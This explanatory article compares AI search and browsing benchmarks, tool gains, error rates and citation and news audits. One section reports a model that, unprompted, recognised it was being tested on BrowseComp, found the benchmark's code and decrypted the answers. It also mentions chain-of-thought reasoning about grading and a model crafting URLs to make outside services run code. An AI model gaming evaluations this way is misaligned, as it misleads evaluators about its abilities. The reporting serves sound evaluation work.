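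A newer model doesn't always search better with the same token budget. Opus 4.7 scored 4.4 points below its predecessor on BrowseComp with the same budget, although it was better at coding. Its score also fell from 91.9% to 59.2% on a test of finding eight items in a 256,000-token text. Weaker handling of long contexts would explain the drop on BrowseComp, but the two declines could have separate causes.

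Later models score close to the maximum on some search tests. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 90.8% in agentic search, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anthropic uses that label for several benchmarks, so the figure may not belong in the table. Claude Fable 5 scored 94.2% on DeepSearchQA, another test of web research, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. OpenAI calls Astra state of the art on browsing in its release page, *GPT-6 Astra*. These tests no longer distinguish the leading models well, because a few ambiguous questions may account for a two-point difference.

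### The same model with and without tools

Comparing a model with itself removes differences in size and training. Anthropic makes this comparison on Humanity's Last Exam, which now has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects. The Decoder's *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement"* gives the pair of scores for an older model, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the release before the current Fable 5.2, gives the other three pairs.

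| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

On this test, tools, including web access, help less when a model scores higher without them. Fable 5.1 without tools scores higher than Opus 4.8 with them.

That result depends heavily on the test. The questions are meant to be hard for specialists and hard to answer with a quick web search, so many of them are limited more by computation than by information. Short factual questions give the opposite result. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA correctly from memory, while *New tools for building agents* (OpenAI, March 2025) reported 90% for a version with web search. The search version had some training of its own, so the comparison is less controlled than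 Anthropic's, but the gap of more than 50 points is too large for that training to explain much of it. With the same base model, browsing added about 52 points on SimpleQA and 1.3 on BrowseComp. The facts needed for SimpleQA usually take one search to find, whereas those for BrowseComp take a long chain of searches.

In Anthropic's tests on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, the model can search the web, fetch pages, run code and call other tools from within that code. The 4.1-point gain therefore doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. A model might use code to finish a calculation or count something it would otherwise estimate.

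Tools other than search can also raise scores substantially. Chartography is a set of 100 questions about specialised charts, such as wind roses and contour maps. Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% on it without tools and 86.2% when it could crop the image and work on the file in a container with standard software libraries. Opus 5 scored 29.6% and 83.0%. On 100 prompts about real PDF documents, thezvi reports that Fable 5 rose from 29.8% to 72.7% with Anthropic's internal software around the model, and to 87.6% with Python tools. None of these gains required finding a new document. Humanity's Last Exam includes some questions with images, so a few of the gains on it may also come from tools other than search.

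More effort doesn't always help these models either. All Things How reports that Opus 4.7 did best on Humanity's Last Exam at its second-highest effort setting. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 scored lower on one coding benchmark at maximum effort, which cost an average of $44.70 per task, than at the setting below.

### Error rates on everyday questions

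Benchmarks consist of unusually hard questions, so they are a poor measure of how often ordinary answers are wrong. OpenAI estimates that rate from thousands of prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. According to Aigazine, GPT-5.2 with thinking made incorrect claims in about 0.8% of cases, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5 and 1.5% for GPT-5.1. The share of responses with at least one major error was 5.8% for GPT-5.2, 7.3% for GPT-5 and 8.8% for GPT-5.1.

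The two measures differ so much because a response makes many claims. If 0.8% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, a response with eight claims has about a 6% chance of containing at least one error. The grader was another AI model with web access, which helps it catch errors. These rates don't show how much browsing helped the model that wrote the answers.

Closed-book error rates also depend on how willing a model is to answer. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but fewer safeguards, declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was about the same. Reporting only the share of correct answers could make this look like an improvement.

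### Answers that leaked onto the web

An agent with web access can sometimes find a benchmark answer that somebody has published. OpenAI encrypts BrowseComp to prevent this, but the decryption key comes with the file, and researchers have printed questions and answers in their papers.

In March 2026, Anthropic ran a better detection program over its BrowseComp transcripts. For Opus 4.6 working as a single agent, the program found three more cases in which the model had reached the answer in an unintended way. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For Sonnet 4.6, the program found nine more cases, which lowered that model's score from 74.72% to 74.01%.

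When several agents worked together, the program flagged 11 questions for each model. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. Opus 4.6 still got 8 of the 11 right, but Sonnet 4.6 got only 5, well below its usual 82%. The leaks had apparently helped Sonnet most on questions it would otherwise have found hard. They changed each model's overall score by less than one point.

Anthropic's engineering note *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) reports that in nine of the eleven Opus cases, the agents came across published answers. In the other two, after long and unsuccessful searches, the model inferred that the question came from a benchmark, worked out which one, found its code online and decrypted the answers. Nobody had instructed it to do this. OpenAI tracks a related behaviour, in which a model reasons in its chain of thought about how it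 will be graded. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this verbalized metagaming.

The corrections suggest that the problem was small in early 2026, but they cover only the cases a program could detect. For the single-agent runs, Anthropic checked only the best-scoring configuration. More capable agents should be better at finding and decrypting answers, especially when they have a large enough budget to continue after ordinary searches fail.

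For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss the test, has Opus 5 review every transcript, and marks an answer wrong if the model took it from such a source. The blocklist can't protect the score measured without tools, because Fable 5.1 may have memorised some published answers in training. The exam dates from early 2025, and the model's training data runs to June 2026. If the model did memorise answers, its score without tools is too high and the gain from tools looks smaller than it is.

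### Undisclosed settings and different search engines

Scores from different companies are hard to compare. In a table from OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, compared with 65.0% for Fable 5.1. Astra's score with tools is also lower than Fable 5.1's score without them. Astra may be weaker on these questions, or it may have had a smaller budget or different tools. Tabbit's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't published the prompts, failures or complete transcripts behind its comparisons, so outsiders can't tell why Astra scored lower.

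Companies also compare models at different effort settings. In one coding result Franzen reports, Fable 5.2 ran at its second-highest setting while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ran at medium. The software around a model affects scores too. noze discusses a score that rose from 63 to 99 when the adapter was changed, and argues that both numbers legitimately measure a complete system but not the model alone.

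Each agent uses its own search engine, which probably affects search scores more than any other detail that companies don't report. On BrowseComp-Plus, a better retriever raised GPT-5's score by 14 points, more than the gap between most neighbouring systems in the BrowseComp table. Browsing restrictions also differ. Anthropic's agent could open only addresses that had appeared in its search results or on pages it had read. The company added this rule after discovering that a model could build web addresses that made outside services run code for it. An agent without the rule could guess the address of a page that no search had returned.

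Refusals also complicate the comparison. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports an independent run in which Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam and refused 9% of the questions because of its safeguards. If the run counted every refusal as wrong, Fable 5 got 58% of the remaining questions right, almost exactly what Anthropic reports for it without tools. The gap of about five points between the two scores would then come from refusals, which make the released product less useful, and not from a difference in the model's ability.

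Long reports have no single correct answer, so their scores depend on a judge. The DRACO benchmark, from the search company Perplexity, grades reports on 100 research tasks using expert-written rubrics for accuracy, depth, presentation and citations. Changing the AI model that applies the rubrics can move a system's score by 10 to 25 points, though the order of the systems stays the same. One judge's ranking may therefore be reliable even when its percentage scores are not.

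### Whether cited pages support the answer

Few readers open every cited link, so auditors check the links and measure both the share of statements that the cited pages fully support and the share of citations that support the statement they're attached to. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check four early products. The cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence.

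Later systems do better on some measures but still leave many statements unsupported. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Wu, Wu and colleagues tested answers to medical questions. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources did not support about 30% of statements, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one such statement. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) audited deep-research agents and ordinary AI search. The share of citations that supported their statements ranged from 40% to 80% across systems.

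An unsupported statement may still be true, since the model may have recalled a fact correctly and cited a page that doesn't mention it. But the reader can't rely on the link. Longer reports are also more likely to contain at least one unsupported statement. If a report has 40 cited statements, each with a 90% chance of being supported, the chance that all 40 are supported is about 1.5%.

In *AI Search Has A Citation Problem* (March 2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search products could identify the sources of news excerpts, which should be much easier than writing a report. They asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL, and used only excerpts that Google could trace to the original article within its first three results. The products answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly,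 mostly without expressing doubt. Since Google could find the articles, the failures came from the products' own search engines, their queries or their use of the results. Some publishers also block AI companies' crawlers, which doesn't affect ordinary Google searches.

### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran the largest audit of AI assistants' answers to news questions, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether it separated fact from opinion.

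They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with attribution missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of poor sourcing.

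This 45% and OpenAI's estimate that 5.8% of GPT-5.2's responses contain a major error measure different things. The journalists counted bad sourcing and missing context as well as false statements, so their 20% for accuracy is the closer comparison. They also asked only about news, where facts change quickly and a model's memory is often out of date. They tested the free versions from mid-2025, which were generally weaker than the reasoning models available to paying customers.

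The prompts probably made sourcing errors more likely, because they asked the assistants to use the participating broadcaster's material where possible. An assistant that attributed another outlet's report to the broadcaster would fail on sourcing even if the facts were right. The journalists also knew which assistant had written each answer, and they work for organisations whose material the AI companies use. Both points make the 45% figure harder to apply to other kinds of question, though neither makes a 20% rate of major accuracy problems acceptable.

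The BBC had run a smaller test several months earlier, in which 51% of answers had significant problems. In the larger audit, 37% of the BBC's share of the answers had such problems. The assistants had probably improved, though different questions or graders could account for some of the difference. All of these products have changed since then, so the rates are a poor guide to how the assistants perform in late 2026.

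### Several causes change at once

The benchmark results show that current products can find obscure facts that would take a person hours to find. In Wei, Sun and colleagues' test, people who searched for up to two hours gave up on about 70% of the BrowseComp questions. The audits show that users still can't assume that a cited claim has been checked. An agent can be very useful for finding a short answer that is easy to verify, but it is much less reliable for a long report in which each statement needs checking.

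Neither comparing successive systems nor switching off their tools shows how much of the progress comes from search. Between Deep Research, which scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, and Fable 5.1, which scored 65.0%, developers changed model size, data, reinforcement learning, tools and budgets. Fable 5.1 scores 60.9% without tools, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on having them during the test. Search training may still have contributed to that score, since practice at planning and checking during searches might also improve closed-book reasoning. The 60.9% also comes from a model trained to use tools, and a model without that training might do better or worse.

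When an audit finds that an answer cites a page that doesn't support it, the auditor usually can't tell whether the system failed to retrieve the right evidence or retrieved it and failed to use it.

Controlled studies such as Zhao and colleagues' comparison with and without search avoid much of this by fixing the model and the documents, but they use older or smaller systems. Developers could do the same for their latest models at little extra cost by testing each one with neither search nor code, with search alone, with code alone and with both. They could also publish results at several token budgets, using the same search engine as their competitors. These four scores for Fable 5.1 would show how much of its 4.1-point gain comes from reading documents and how much from running code.
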